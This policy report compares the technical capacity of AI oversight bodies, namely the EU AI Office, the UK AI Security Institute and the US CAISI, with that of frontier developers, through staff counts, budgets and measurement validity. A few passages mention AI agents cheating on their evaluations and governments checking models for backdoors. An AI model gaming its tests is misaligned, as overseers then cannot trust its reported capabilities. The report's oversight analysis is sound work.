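# Measuring the Technical Capacity Gap Between AI Regulators and AI Developers

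## What the capacity gap is and how it can be measured

The technical capacity of a public body that oversees artificial intelligence is its ability to understand, test and challenge what AI developers build and claim. The body may use its own staff and equipment or borrow them from universities, contractors and other agencies. The capacity gap is how far that ability falls short of a standard, and people use two different standards. The parity standard compares the body with the developers, so a gap exists wherever the government has fewer engineers, lower pay or less computing power than the companies. The other standard compares the body with its own duties, so a gap exists wherever it cannot do its job properly. A body can meet one standard and fail the other. For example, a tax office employs far fewer accountants than the firms it audits and may still audit them well. An agency with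 as many engineers as an AI developer, however, could not test a model that the developer declined to show it.

Von Knebel argued in *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, that almost all the expertise in the most advanced AI is inside the companies that governments want to oversee. Regulators have small budgets compared with industry research spending, struggle to hire and keep specialists, and cannot see much of what companies treat as proprietary. Von Knebel fears "information capture", in which a regulator that cannot evaluate claims for itself ends up basing its decisions on whatever evidence the companies chose to supply.

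### The main oversight bodies

Some oversight bodies are regulators, with legal power to demand information, set conditions or impose penalties. Others are government evaluators, which test AI models but may lack those powers. The European Union has regulators, while the United Kingdom and the United States mostly have evaluators for frontier AI.

The AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission, which created it in January 2024. OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) lists standards work, codes of practice and safety research among its functions alongside enforcement. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, it alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, meaning models such as GPT-5 or Gemini 3 that can perform a wide range of tasks. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a class presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ elementary calculations.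 The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists its powers: the Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and fine the company (Article 101). Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying on 11 September that the Commission could also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by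 Mätzler, who represents some of the providers.

National authorities in the 27 member states enforce most of the AI Act's rules for AI systems, meaning finished products rather than the general-purpose models underneath them. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes the two kinds of authority that each state must name. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on sale and can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines, so it is a regulator in the full sense. A notifying authority approves the separate bodies that assess "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, before those systems reach the market, but it does no testing itself. States had to name both by August 2025. By March 2026, the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight states. Amendments to the Act have since delayed the high-risk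 rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU law already regulates, so many of these authorities have not yet started most of their work.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government evaluator founded in November 2023 and known until February 2025 as the AI Safety Institute. Its staff test leading models before and after release, brief British and allied governments on the results, and research safeguards and ways to keep AI systems under control. It relies on companies to share their models voluntarily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, pointed out that AISI has no legal power to compel access and that only legislation could change this. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached the same conclusion in November 2026. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026),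 says that "AISI is not a regulator" and lists ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of statutory access to models, independent verification of safety claims, and any power to halt a deployment.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The administration recently renamed it, and the NIST page that sets out its mandate, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses the new name. CAISI signs voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, examines foreign models for backdoors and helps to write guidelines. It regulates nobody, and its mandate includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary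 regulation" by foreign governments. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described the center as having no permanent leader and no longer publishing its research on how safely AI systems perform. NIST is, however, taking comments until February 2027 on its draft guidance for evaluating "uplift", the extra ability a model gives its user.

National security agencies also do part of the American work, mostly out of public view. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, set up a classified assessment of what AI models can do in cyberspace. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models up to 30 days before their first release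 to selected partners. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A measure of American capacity based on public records will therefore miss whatever capacity these agencies have.

### What there is to check

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese ones include Z.ai, which publishes the weights of its models (the numbers a model learns in training) for anyone to download. CAISI could therefore assess Z.ai's GLM-5.2 from a public copy, but only people given access by the company can examine a closed model before its release.

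A regulator needs to be able to check at least five kinds of work by these companies. Capability tests measure what a model can do, especially dangerous things such as helping with a cyberattack. To check a test, the regulator has to rerun it or design a better one, and has to know how tests can mislead. CAISI's researchers, for example, have written about AI agents that cheat on their evaluations. Safeguards are the refusals, filters and monitoring meant to prevent misuse of a model's dangerous abilities, and the usual way to check them is to try to break them. Security means protecting the model's weights from theft and containing agents during training and testing. An inspector cannot judge security by chatting with the model and has to see the company's internal systems.

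The other two kinds of work are reviewing risk reports and checking incident reports. In a risk report, a developer explains why it considers a model safe enough to use or release, and someone working for the government has to judge whether the tests support that conclusion. An incident report describes what went wrong, and checking it requires logs and people who can reconstruct events from them. Not every country requires such reports. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) shows that in October 2026 the British government was still considering how serious AI incidents and near misses could be identified and reported.

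Governments need experts to enforce AI policy, but also for two earlier jobs that Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) describe in *Position*. The first is informing policy priorities, which requires knowing what AI systems can and cannot do. The second is turning a policy into workable criteria, such as what makes a system high-risk or what a developer has to disclose. They also compared policy documents from the EU, the US and China with the research of the day, and found rules that relied on tools nobody had. For many risks no evaluation existed, and no method could verify whether someone was training a large model. These shortfalls complicate any measurement of the gap because they are in the science itself, and a regulator cannot fix them by hiring. The tools have improved since, and several national institutes now use Inspect, AISI's open-source software for running evaluations, but it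 is still worth asking how much of any measured gap developers share.

### The parts of technical capacity

Technical capacity has six parts. The first is staff with hands-on skill in machine learning, software, security or a science that the tests draw on, such as microbiology. The second is money to pay them and to hire outside help. The third is computing power to run evaluations, which can require a lot of it when agents work for hours on a task. The fourth is access to the models, ideally before release and with some safeguards switched off, and to internal documents and logs. The fifth is legal authority to make requests binding. The sixth is organisation, which includes stable leadership, freedom to report unwelcome findings, a way to keep what staff have learned after they leave, and a way to get test results to somebody who can act on them.

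How far can plenty of one part make up for a shortage of another? Suppose a year's evaluations require an amount *r* of each part and the body has an amount *x*. If the parts were interchangeable, one could add them up, and a rich body could buy its way past any weakness. If every part is indispensable, the share of the work that the body can complete is at most the smallest of the ratios:

min(*x*₁/*r*₁, *x*₂/*r*₂, … , *x*₆/*r*₆)

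A team with the staff and computing power for ten evaluations a year, and access to two models, evaluates two models. Doubling the staff changes nothing. (Treating authority or organisation as a quantity is a stretch, but the logic carries over.)

Real regulators fall between the two cases. A regulator with enough money can get computing power quickly, but public pay scales and hiring rules slow its recruitment. Skilled testers can partly make up for limited access by probing a released model from outside, though they learn little about its internals and nothing about versions the company does not release. Borrowed experts can fill a vacancy, but von Knebel warns that borrowing experts without building in-house capacity may leave a regulator more dependent over time. A larger budget also does not give a regulator more legal authority, which only a legislature can grant.

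The existing bodies have different strengths and weaknesses. By its own account, the AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to public supercomputers. But it lost early access to new American models for 17 days in the autumn of 2026 because the White House had asked the companies to hold them back. The AI Office has the legal powers that AISI lacks, but Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 people just before it was due to start using them. CAISI has little money, no compulsory powers and currently no permanent head. Ranking the three on a single scale would require deciding how many engineers a given amount of authority is worth, and I know of no principled way to do that.

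### From inputs to outcomes

People who evaluate public programmes usually arrange their measures in a chain of inputs, activities, outputs and outcomes. Inputs are what a body has, such as staff and funds. Activities are what it does with them, such as testing a model or requesting information. Outputs are what it produces, such as an evaluation report or an order to fix a safeguard. Outcomes are the resulting changes in the world, which for AI oversight would mean fewer or milder accidents and less misuse. *Measuring Regulatory Performance*, a 2012 paper for the OECD by the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, applies a version of this chain to regulation and includes a separate step between outputs and outcomes, in which the regulated company changes its behaviour. This step matters because even a good report on a weak safeguard won't prevent harm if the developer releases the model without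 fixing it.

Coglianese advises measuring, wherever possible, the problem that the regulation was meant to solve, and then asking what would have happened without the regulation. A fall in accidents after a new agency opens does not prove that the agency caused it, because the companies may have improved for other reasons.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama reached a different conclusion in "What Is Governance?" (2013), an article on how to measure the quality of a state's executive branch. He compared four approaches: procedures, capacity (resources and the professionalism of officials), outputs, and autonomy (how much discretion politicians leave to the agency). He rejected outputs, by which he meant results such as health and education, which lie at the outcome end of Coglianese's chain. Test scores, for example, depend on families as well as schools, so good scores are poor evidence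 of a good ministry. He proposed measuring capacity and autonomy together.

Coglianese and Fukuyama disagree partly because Coglianese asks whether a rule worked, while Fukuyama asks how good the bureaucracy is. Still, Fukuyama's objection is strong in frontier AI, where the worst harms are rare or have never happened. A year without a catastrophe is what one would expect under excellent oversight and quite possibly under none. Measurement therefore has to rely more on inputs, which are easy to count but provide the weakest evidence. Fukuyama's second dimension also captures something that a head count misses. An agency with no discretion cannot use its experts' judgement, one with total discretion answers to nobody, and he thought that the right amount rises with the agency's competence. Officials at CAISI were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A head count would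 not register the change, but critics told ABC News that CAISI's findings could be altered or muted, while others expected it to gain prominence and perhaps funding.

The methods for measuring the gap sit at different points on the chain:

| Method | What it measures | Place on the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Counting technical staff | People in post, by skill | Inputs |
| Comparing budgets | Public funds against developers' spending | Inputs |
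| Task-based estimates | Staff and money that a list of duties requires | Inputs, derived from activities |
| Ratios from other industries | Staff per reactor, airline, medicine or bank | Inputs |
| Surveys and self-assessments | Regulators' own view of their abilities | Inputs and activities |
| Outside audits | Whether a body can do, and does, its job | Inputs to outputs |
| National AI readiness indices | Strategies, laws, skills and infrastructure | Mostly inputs |
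| Record of government evaluators | Tests, reports and tools | Outputs |
| Real incidents | Detection, response and harm | Activities to outcomes |

### Whether the number measures capacity

The main difficulty in measuring the capacity gap is construct validity, or whether a measure captures what it is supposed to. The term comes from psychology, where researchers use tests to measure things they cannot observe directly, such as intelligence and anxiety. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out what it takes to show that such a test has construct validity. A count of an agency's staff can be accurate and still be a bad measure of whether the agency can evaluate a model.

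Technical capacity is a construct of this kind, and the figures already mentioned are accurate but weak evidence of it. The figure of eight national contact points comes from the Commission's list, which records notifications. A member state might have a competent authority but be late in filing its notification, or have filed one for an office with no staff. The "over £1.5 billion of compute" to which AISI has priority access is the value of public programmes it shares with other users, not the amount of computing its evaluations get. A measure of CAISI's capacity based on its published assessments would have collapsed when it stopped publishing them, even if its testers had carried on as before.

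Different measures of capacity should roughly agree, so if a body scores well on staffing but does badly in an outside audit, the difference needs an explanation. A good measure should also predict performance, so agencies with higher scores should find more of the existing faults. Testing this prediction requires many agencies and a long record. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count institutes modelled on AISI in ten other countries, and AISI itself is barely three years old, so for now most of the evidence on prediction has to come from older regulators in other industries.

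## Counting technical staff

The most common measure of an oversight body's capacity is the number of its technical staff. This count depends on which body the researcher picks, which of its people they classify as technical, and the date they use. Each choice can change the result by a factor of two or more.

The published figures for AISI show how easily technical staff can be confused with total staff. In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported "roughly 100 employees". But AISI had about 250 people in August 2025, some 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Nobody has reported that AISI lost more than half its staff in between. The newspaper's number is close to AISI's own figure for technical staff, and is probably that figure mislabelled.

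### From a staff list to a number

The first choice is which unit to count. A March presentation by NIST (2026) shows that the agency splits its AI work between CAISI and its Information Technology Laboratory, so a count of CAISI leaves out colleagues who also test AI and write guidelines. In October 2026, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. The choice of unit also matters here, because if they move, a count of CAISI falls by three while a count of the federal government's AI evaluators stays the same.

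The date matters because these bodies change quickly and their websites lag behind. The AI Security Institute claims "100+ technical staff" on an undated page that names Adam Beaumont as interim director. The page is probably older than 7 September 2026, when the Business and Trade Committee (2026) addressed a letter to Henry de Zoete as director. The European Commission's *European AI Office* page mentions a political agreement of 7 May 2026 but still lists "more than 125" staff, a number already in use in 2025.

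Some people, such as contractors and staff on loan, are harder to classify. Suppose an agency has 40 authorised posts and 30 people in them. Six of the 30 work half time, so the agency has 27 full-time equivalents (FTE). Two full-time engineers are on loan to a ministry, which leaves 25. Universities have lent the agency three full-time researchers, and four contractors each work a quarter of the week, which brings the total to 29. The agency could truthfully report 40, 30, 27, 25 or 29. For measuring capacity, 29 is the best of these if the agency lists the borrowed people separately, since their employers can take them back. The ten vacancies also belong on a separate line, because they show what the agency was allowed to hire but add nothing to its current capacity.

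Part-time advisers can badly inflate a count of technical staff. The AI Office has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If each expert worked ten days a year for the Office, the panel would add fewer than three full-time equivalents.

### Who counts as technical

Counting by job title is the easiest method because it uses the employer's own categories, but those categories can be broad. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) is a recruitment notice, closed in September, for "technology specialists" with any of ten kinds of background. Almost anyone would call machine learning, security and model evaluation technical. The list also includes social scientists who run surveys, project managers, compliance auditors, and forecasters who study the economics of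 AI. The Office may well need all of them, but some could do their jobs without ever running a model.

Counting by qualification means looking at what people studied or did before they joined. This guards against job titles that overstate technical skill, but it includes a computer scientist who has spent ten years writing policy and leaves out a self-taught hacker. It also depends on records that outsiders rarely have. The Commission's notice requires legal officers to have a law degree and at least two years of relevant experience. It names no degree subject or minimum experience for technology specialists, so an outsider who knew how many the Office had hired still could not tell how many had trained in a technical field.

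The strictest definition counts only people who work directly on models, for example those who spend at least half their time building evaluations, running them or attacking safeguards. It comes closest to measuring the ability to test developers' claims, but only the employer can apply it properly, because no one else knows how staff spend their time. It may also exclude an excellent engineer who becomes head of a unit.

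Outsiders have three main sources on technical staff numbers. Official statements are the easiest to find, but they tend to use phrases such as "more than" and don't clearly separate planned hires from current staff. Answers to parliamentary questions are better because they put a dated figure on the record and members can ask follow-ups, though officials still choose the categories. LinkedIn profiles show previous jobs and when people joined and left, which official totals leave out. Transformer used them to find that at least two people had left the AI Office for AISI in 2025. But people write their own job titles, forget to update them, or have no profile, and staff who do classified work have good reason to stay off the site. LinkedIn is therefore better for tracing individuals than for counting staff.

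### The AI Office's 140 people

The AI Office's best-known staff number, more than 140, started as a plan. Internal Commission minutes seen by Euronews (2024) in February 2024 put the expected staff at about 100, with 80 recruited from elsewhere and 20 transferred from within the Commission. In May the Commission announced that the office would employ more than 140 people when it began work on 16 June, according to Law Society Gazette's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). EUbusiness carried a description of the office as "employing more than 140 staff", which reads as though they were already working there.

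The Office did not open with the number of staff it had announced. An article in the European Business Review put the staff at around 85 in early 2025, and Euronews (2025) reported 100 that May, with a plan to reach 140 full-time positions by the end of the year. By the autumn the Office had more than 125 people and planned to recruit another 35 by year-end, which would have brought the total to about 160. But in June 2026 the total was "more than 140", as the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament. The Office therefore took about two years to reach the size announced for its first day. Measured from the 2024 announcement, the staff would appear not to have grown, although it had grown by roughly two thirds since early 2025.

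Not all of the AI Office's 140 staff check what AI developers do. The total includes lawyers, economists, policy specialists and administrative assistants, and several of the Office's six units fund research or promote the use of AI, for instance in medicine. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, by Pisonero Hernández, reports Virkkunen's answer that over 40 people work in the AI safety unit, "the majority of whom have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity". A majority of at least 41 people implies at least 21 technical staff, or about 15% of the Office. The actual number is surely higher, since the other units employ technology specialists too. The Office recruited 27 people under that title in two hiring rounds in 2024, but how many are still there, and in which units, is not public.

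The most useful figure for enforcement comes from Politis, which reported in August 2026 that the two responsible units, one for safety and one for regulation and compliance, employed 71 people between them. Stan's figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models would leave 35 for the other. Stan's figure is lower than the "over 40" that Virkkunen had given two months earlier. People may have left over the summer, or her figure may have included trainees or seconded staff that the later one left out. The gap of five or so is more than a tenth of the unit.

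The total also hides an improvement in staffing for the AI Act. In early 2025, only about 30 of the Office's 85 staff worked on the law, according to the European Business Review. If the 71 people in the two enforcement units are a fair comparison, that number has more than doubled, and their share of the Office has risen from about a third to a half.

The reports of further hiring in August come from the Commission's recruitment notice, which estimates "approximately 40 job opportunities" in 2027. Adding these to the 71 and reporting 111 would be a mistake. The jobs depend on the 2027 budget, and the Commission reserves the right to postpone or cancel them. They cover lawyers, operations staff and paralegals as well as technology specialists, and the notice does not give the number of each. The contracts run for one year at first and can be extended to six years in total, so some of the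 new hires may only replace people who leave.

### AISI, CAISI and the American states

According to AISI's August 2025 figures, 90 of its 250 staff (36%) were technical, which leaves nearly two other employees for each technical one. This is hard to reconcile with a ratio used by IFP, a Washington think tank, to estimate what CAISI would need. IFP assumed six to ten technical staff for every support worker and described this as in line with AISI and METR, a non-profit that evaluates models. Both can be right only if most of AISI's 160 non-technical employees are not support staff. IFP does treat policy teams separately from support, and AISI has policy and strategy teams, but those teams would have to account for well over 100 people. Applying IFP's ratio to AISI's total headcount would greatly overstate the number of technical staff.

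Comparisons between bodies can also mislead when they define staff differently for each one. The European Business Review article argued in early 2025 that Britain had "five times the capacity of the EU for AI oversight". It divided AISI's whole staff of over 150 by the 30 people in the AI Office who worked on the AI Act. Comparing total staff gives a ratio of less than two to one. The article's method is partly defensible, since all of AISI works on advanced AI and much of the AI Office does not. But it counted AISI's administrators and left out most of the AI Office's.

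CAISI's public pages give no headcount, so outsiders have to infer one. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that AISI had more than three times CAISI's staff. CAISI therefore had at most 83 people if AISI had 250, or at most 33 if the comparison used the figure of 100 for AISI. NIST's (2024) budget request for the 2025 fiscal year, which sought 44 additional positions for AI research, testing and standards, is not a substitute for a headcount. The positions were spread across NIST's laboratory programmes, and the request does not show that any were filled.

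It is easier to tell how CAISI's staffing is changing than how many staff it has. *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) reported that in March 2026 the centre was inviting AI experts to express interest in working there. By 30 September, NIST's *Careers at CAISI* page listed six teams, covering agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, frontier assessment and partnerships, but none was hiring. The applied systems team does take part in a research associateship programme run through the National Academies, which is one way CAISI could gain researchers who would not appear on a list of its employees.

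Technical staff are even harder to count in the American states that have passed frontier AI laws. California's law, SB 53, requires companies to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and leaves penalties to the attorney general. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, creates an office within the Department of Financial Services. Neither state appears to have published the number of people working on frontier AI. Either agency's total headcount would be a poor substitute, since most of the California agency's employees deal with wildfires and earthquakes, and most of the New York agency's deal with banks and insurers.

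The remaining evidence concerns individuals. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists a contributor who has moved from the University of Oxford to California's Office of Emergency Services, so the state has at least one technical staff member. Two other contributors have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Ratios to the developers

Staff numbers for developers are hard to find. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also employ thousands of people each, but Google's parent company publishes a staff total only for the whole group. The ratios below therefore use only OpenAI, at its March size and at its planned size.

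| Who is counted on the public side | Staff | OpenAI employees per person (at 4,500) | OpenAI employees per person (at 8,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, everyone (August 2025) | about 250 | 18 | 32 |
| AISI, technical staff (2026) | over 100 | up to 45 | up to 80 |
| CAISI, everyone (inferred, July 2026) | at most 83 | at least 54 | at least 96 |
| AI Office, everyone (June 2026) | over 140 | up to 32 | up to 57 |
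| AI Office, two enforcement units (August 2026) | 71 | 63 | 113 |
| AI Office, safety unit (June 2026) | over 40 | up to 113 | up to 200 |
| AI Office, safety unit staff with technical backgrounds (June 2026) | at least 21 | up to 214 | up to 381 |

At OpenAI's March headcount, the ratio for the AI Office ranges from 32 to 214, depending only on which of the Office's staff are counted. The larger ratios overstate the gap in technical staff, because they compare the Office's technical staff with all of OpenAI's employees, including salespeople and lawyers. If half of OpenAI's employees were technical, those ratios would halve. But the Office oversees every company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, and including more developers would raise all the ratios.

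Evaluators are better compared with the developers' own safety and evaluation staff, because checking the work takes fewer people than doing it. Developers publish the least about these staff, however, and the few public figures are old. In August 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that the number of people there working on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, had fallen from about 30 to about 16. A year later AISI had some 90 technical staff, more than five times as many. The comparison is loose, because Kokotajlo was counting one kind of safety work and AISI does several, and because OpenAI has grown a great deal since. Still, the government side can be several times larger than the developer side or two hundred times smaller, depending on which staff are compared.

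### Two earlier counts

Researchers tried to count technical staff at regulators before frontier AI became a concern. In 2020 Brave, which makes a privacy-focused web browser, published a count of technology specialists at Europe's data protection authorities, which enforce the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. Only five of the 28 national authorities had more than ten specialists. Almost a third of the specialists worked for Germany's federal and regional authorities. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office was the largest authority in Europe, with 680 staff, but only about 3% of them, or some 20 people, worked on technical privacy problems.

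Brave had an interest in the result, which it used to urge the European Commission to act against member states for underfunding their authorities. Its basic approach was still sound. By asking the same question about every authority, it exposed a weakness at the British office that total staff numbers would not have shown, since the office would have ranked first on that measure. The count could not establish whether 20 specialists were too few for the British caseload, or whether authorities with more specialists caught more violations.

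The UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, which became AISI, tried to measure expertise instead of people. In September 2023 it reported that its researchers had 50 years of combined experience at the frontier of AI, and by the end of October the figure was 150. The measure is a simple sum. If researcher *i* has *e*ᵢ years of experience, the team's total is

*E* = *e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ

Adding up years of experience gives a veteran more weight than a recent graduate, which a headcount does not. But a total of 50 years could mean five people with ten years each or 25 people with two, and those teams would be good at different things. The total for a team of *n* people also rises by *n* every year if nobody joins or leaves, so the team appears to improve steadily without hiring. Somebody also has to decide which years count. A decade of research on image recognition is experience in machine learning,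 but it may include little work on the large language models that the Taskforce was set up to examine. Publishing the number of researchers and their median experience alongside the total would remove most of the ambiguity.

### What a headcount misses

Seniority matters more in a small team than in a large one. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, previously led work on aligning models at OpenAI. Transformer describes the centre as widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington. Christiano counts the same as a new graduate in a headcount. A developer may also take a challenge from a well-known researcher more seriously, though nobody has measured how much difference that makes.

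Vacancies in senior posts barely change a staff total. Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024) reported that the new office had filled all but two of its senior posts. The two vacancies, head of AI safety and chief scientific adviser, were the posts most concerned with the technical side of the job. The safety post was still vacant in mid-September 2025, at least 15 months after the Office opened. According to MLex, it then went to Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy. The Office still lacked a scientific adviser at that point, and only by August 2026 had it appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford. In a staff of 125, the two vacancies made a difference of less than 2%.

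Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told Transformer that recruitment to the AI Office took several months in 2025 and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff normally have to be EU citizens, and there was pressure to balance nationalities, which narrowed the field further. If an agency published when each technical post opened and when the new hire started, anyone could calculate the working time lost to slow hiring. Ten posts that each stay empty for six months add up to five person-years of lost work, even if the agency meets its staffing target on 31 December.

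A stable headcount does not show turnover. If ten people leave and ten arrive, the total stays the same, but the newcomers have to learn the work and may never meet the people they replaced. CAISI had extreme turnover in its leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that the head of NIST took over as acting director. ABC News also mentions staff departures but gives no number. Turnover is usually measured as the number of people who leave in a year divided by the average number employed. This rate would be most informative for technical staff alone, but none of the three main bodies appears to publish it.

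Some technical staff may also be unable to do particular tasks. Britain's lengthy security clearance process can keep experts who have not lived in the UK for long from sharing what they know in classified settings, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. AISI recruits people of nearly all nationalities for many technical roles, which helps it hire quickly, but some of them may be unable to brief the officials who most need their results.

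Staff skills also have to match the regulator's tasks. Virkkunen singled out cybersecurity among the technical backgrounds in the AI Office's safety unit. Cybersecurity skills suit security inspections and tests of whether a model can help with hacking, but they are less useful for judging whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, which the Office also has to assess. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that governing AI agents takes deep technical expertise that governments currently struggle to provide. A team with the right skills for its tasks in 2024 may therefore not have them now.

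A more informative count would give the number of people able to lead each kind of check, such as biological evaluations or reviews of risk reports. For a unit with 20 security engineers and no biologists, it would show zero for biology, which readers couldn't see from a total of 20 technical staff. CAISI partly does this by listing its teams, but the list doesn't include staff numbers.

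## Comparing budgets with developers' spending

A budget comparison divides a developer's yearly revenue or spending by an oversight body's yearly budget. Money pays for computing, contractors and outside research as well as staff, so the ratio should capture parts of capacity that a headcount leaves out. A researcher has to choose which budget and which company figure to use, then convert both to the same currency and period. Few published comparisons explain these choices, although they can change the ratio more than a thousandfold.

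### CAISI's four budgets

For the 2026 fiscal year, which ended in September, CAISI's budget was $10 million, $11 million, $15 million or $55 million, depending on what one counts. The lowest and highest figures come from instructions Congress attached to its spending bill. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes them as "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement work and "up to" $10 million for CAISI. NIST could therefore have given CAISI less than $10 million and still followed the instructions. The wording also leaves some doubt about whether the $10 million is part of the $55 million. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), treated it as part in a letter asking House appropriators for more money.

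NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026) gave CAISI a slightly higher base of $11.0 million in *NIST Budget Update*. This is above Congress's ceiling, so it presumably includes money from elsewhere in NIST's laboratory budget.

IFP estimated the $15 million by adding to the appropriation half of a $10 million loan that covered 2025 and 2026. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends federal agencies money to improve their technology. IFP acknowledges that the loan predates CAISI's current mandate and had a narrower purpose, but counts it because the work overlaps. A loan may also have to be repaid from later budgets. When the House Science Committee considered a bill on CAISI in June 2026, Representative Zoe Lofgren proposed an amendment on reimbursing loans, then withdrew it.

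The $15 million figure is probably the closest measure of the testing CAISI could afford in 2026, but $10 million or $11 million is a better measure of the funding it can rely on from year to year. The $55 million covers all of NIST's AI work, much of which has little to do with checking frontier models.

The administration requested $28 million for CAISI for 2027, according to Gates and Szakal, or $27 million, according to IFP. That is nearly three times the 2026 appropriation but less than twice IFP's $15 million. The same request would cut laboratory funding at NIST, which hosts CAISI, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. CAISI relies on NIST for buildings and other things that its own budget does not show. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, mentions reports that NIST's offices are "crumbling".

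Congress has not settled CAISI's funding for fiscal year 2027. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version of the spending bills on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. Agencies are running on a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Stopgap laws usually hold spending near the previous year's level, so CAISI probably started the fiscal year at an annual rate of about $10 million.

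A separate bill would give CAISI a permanent basis in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee approved it unanimously. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Neither the $20 million nor the $28 million is a budget yet.

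### Annual and multi-year money

AISI puts its funding at £66 million per financial year, or about $89 million at October's exchange rate. That is £264,000 for each of its roughly 250 staff, well above a civil service salary even with pensions and office costs, so a good part of the money must go to other things, including outside research. SC Magazine UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*, for example, describes a £5 million fund with grants of up to £200,000 per project. Grants can produce useful methods, but the researchers they fund work for universities, so AISI cannot assign them to examine a model at short notice.

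The British government announced a further £120 million for AISI in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. This would raise AISI's annual budget to £96 million if spread over four years, or to £186 million if AISI received it all in one year. A separate £100 million in the same package is for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and is not part of AISI's budget, though it may add to Britain's ability to test models for biological risks.

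AISI's initial funding could mislead in the same way. Transformer reported in 2025 that AISI "began with £100m", more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. Someone who mistook the £100 million for an annual budget would conclude that AISI's budget has since been cut by a third.

The AI Office's €46.5 million, then worth about $55 million, is also unlikely to be one year's staff costs. Transformer found recent job advertisements at the Office with salaries between $55,000 and $120,000. At those rates, 140 people would cost between $8 million and $17 million a year before pensions and overheads, so the sum would pay their salaries for three to seven years. Either it covers several years or most of it is for something other than staff. The Office is part of a Commission department, which makes its running costs hard to separate from the rest of the department's.

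A public body's budget becomes harder to follow when the body moves within government. In July 2026 a minister confirmed that AISI would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. Anyone comparing AISI's spending before and after the move will have to check that both figures include the same shared services.

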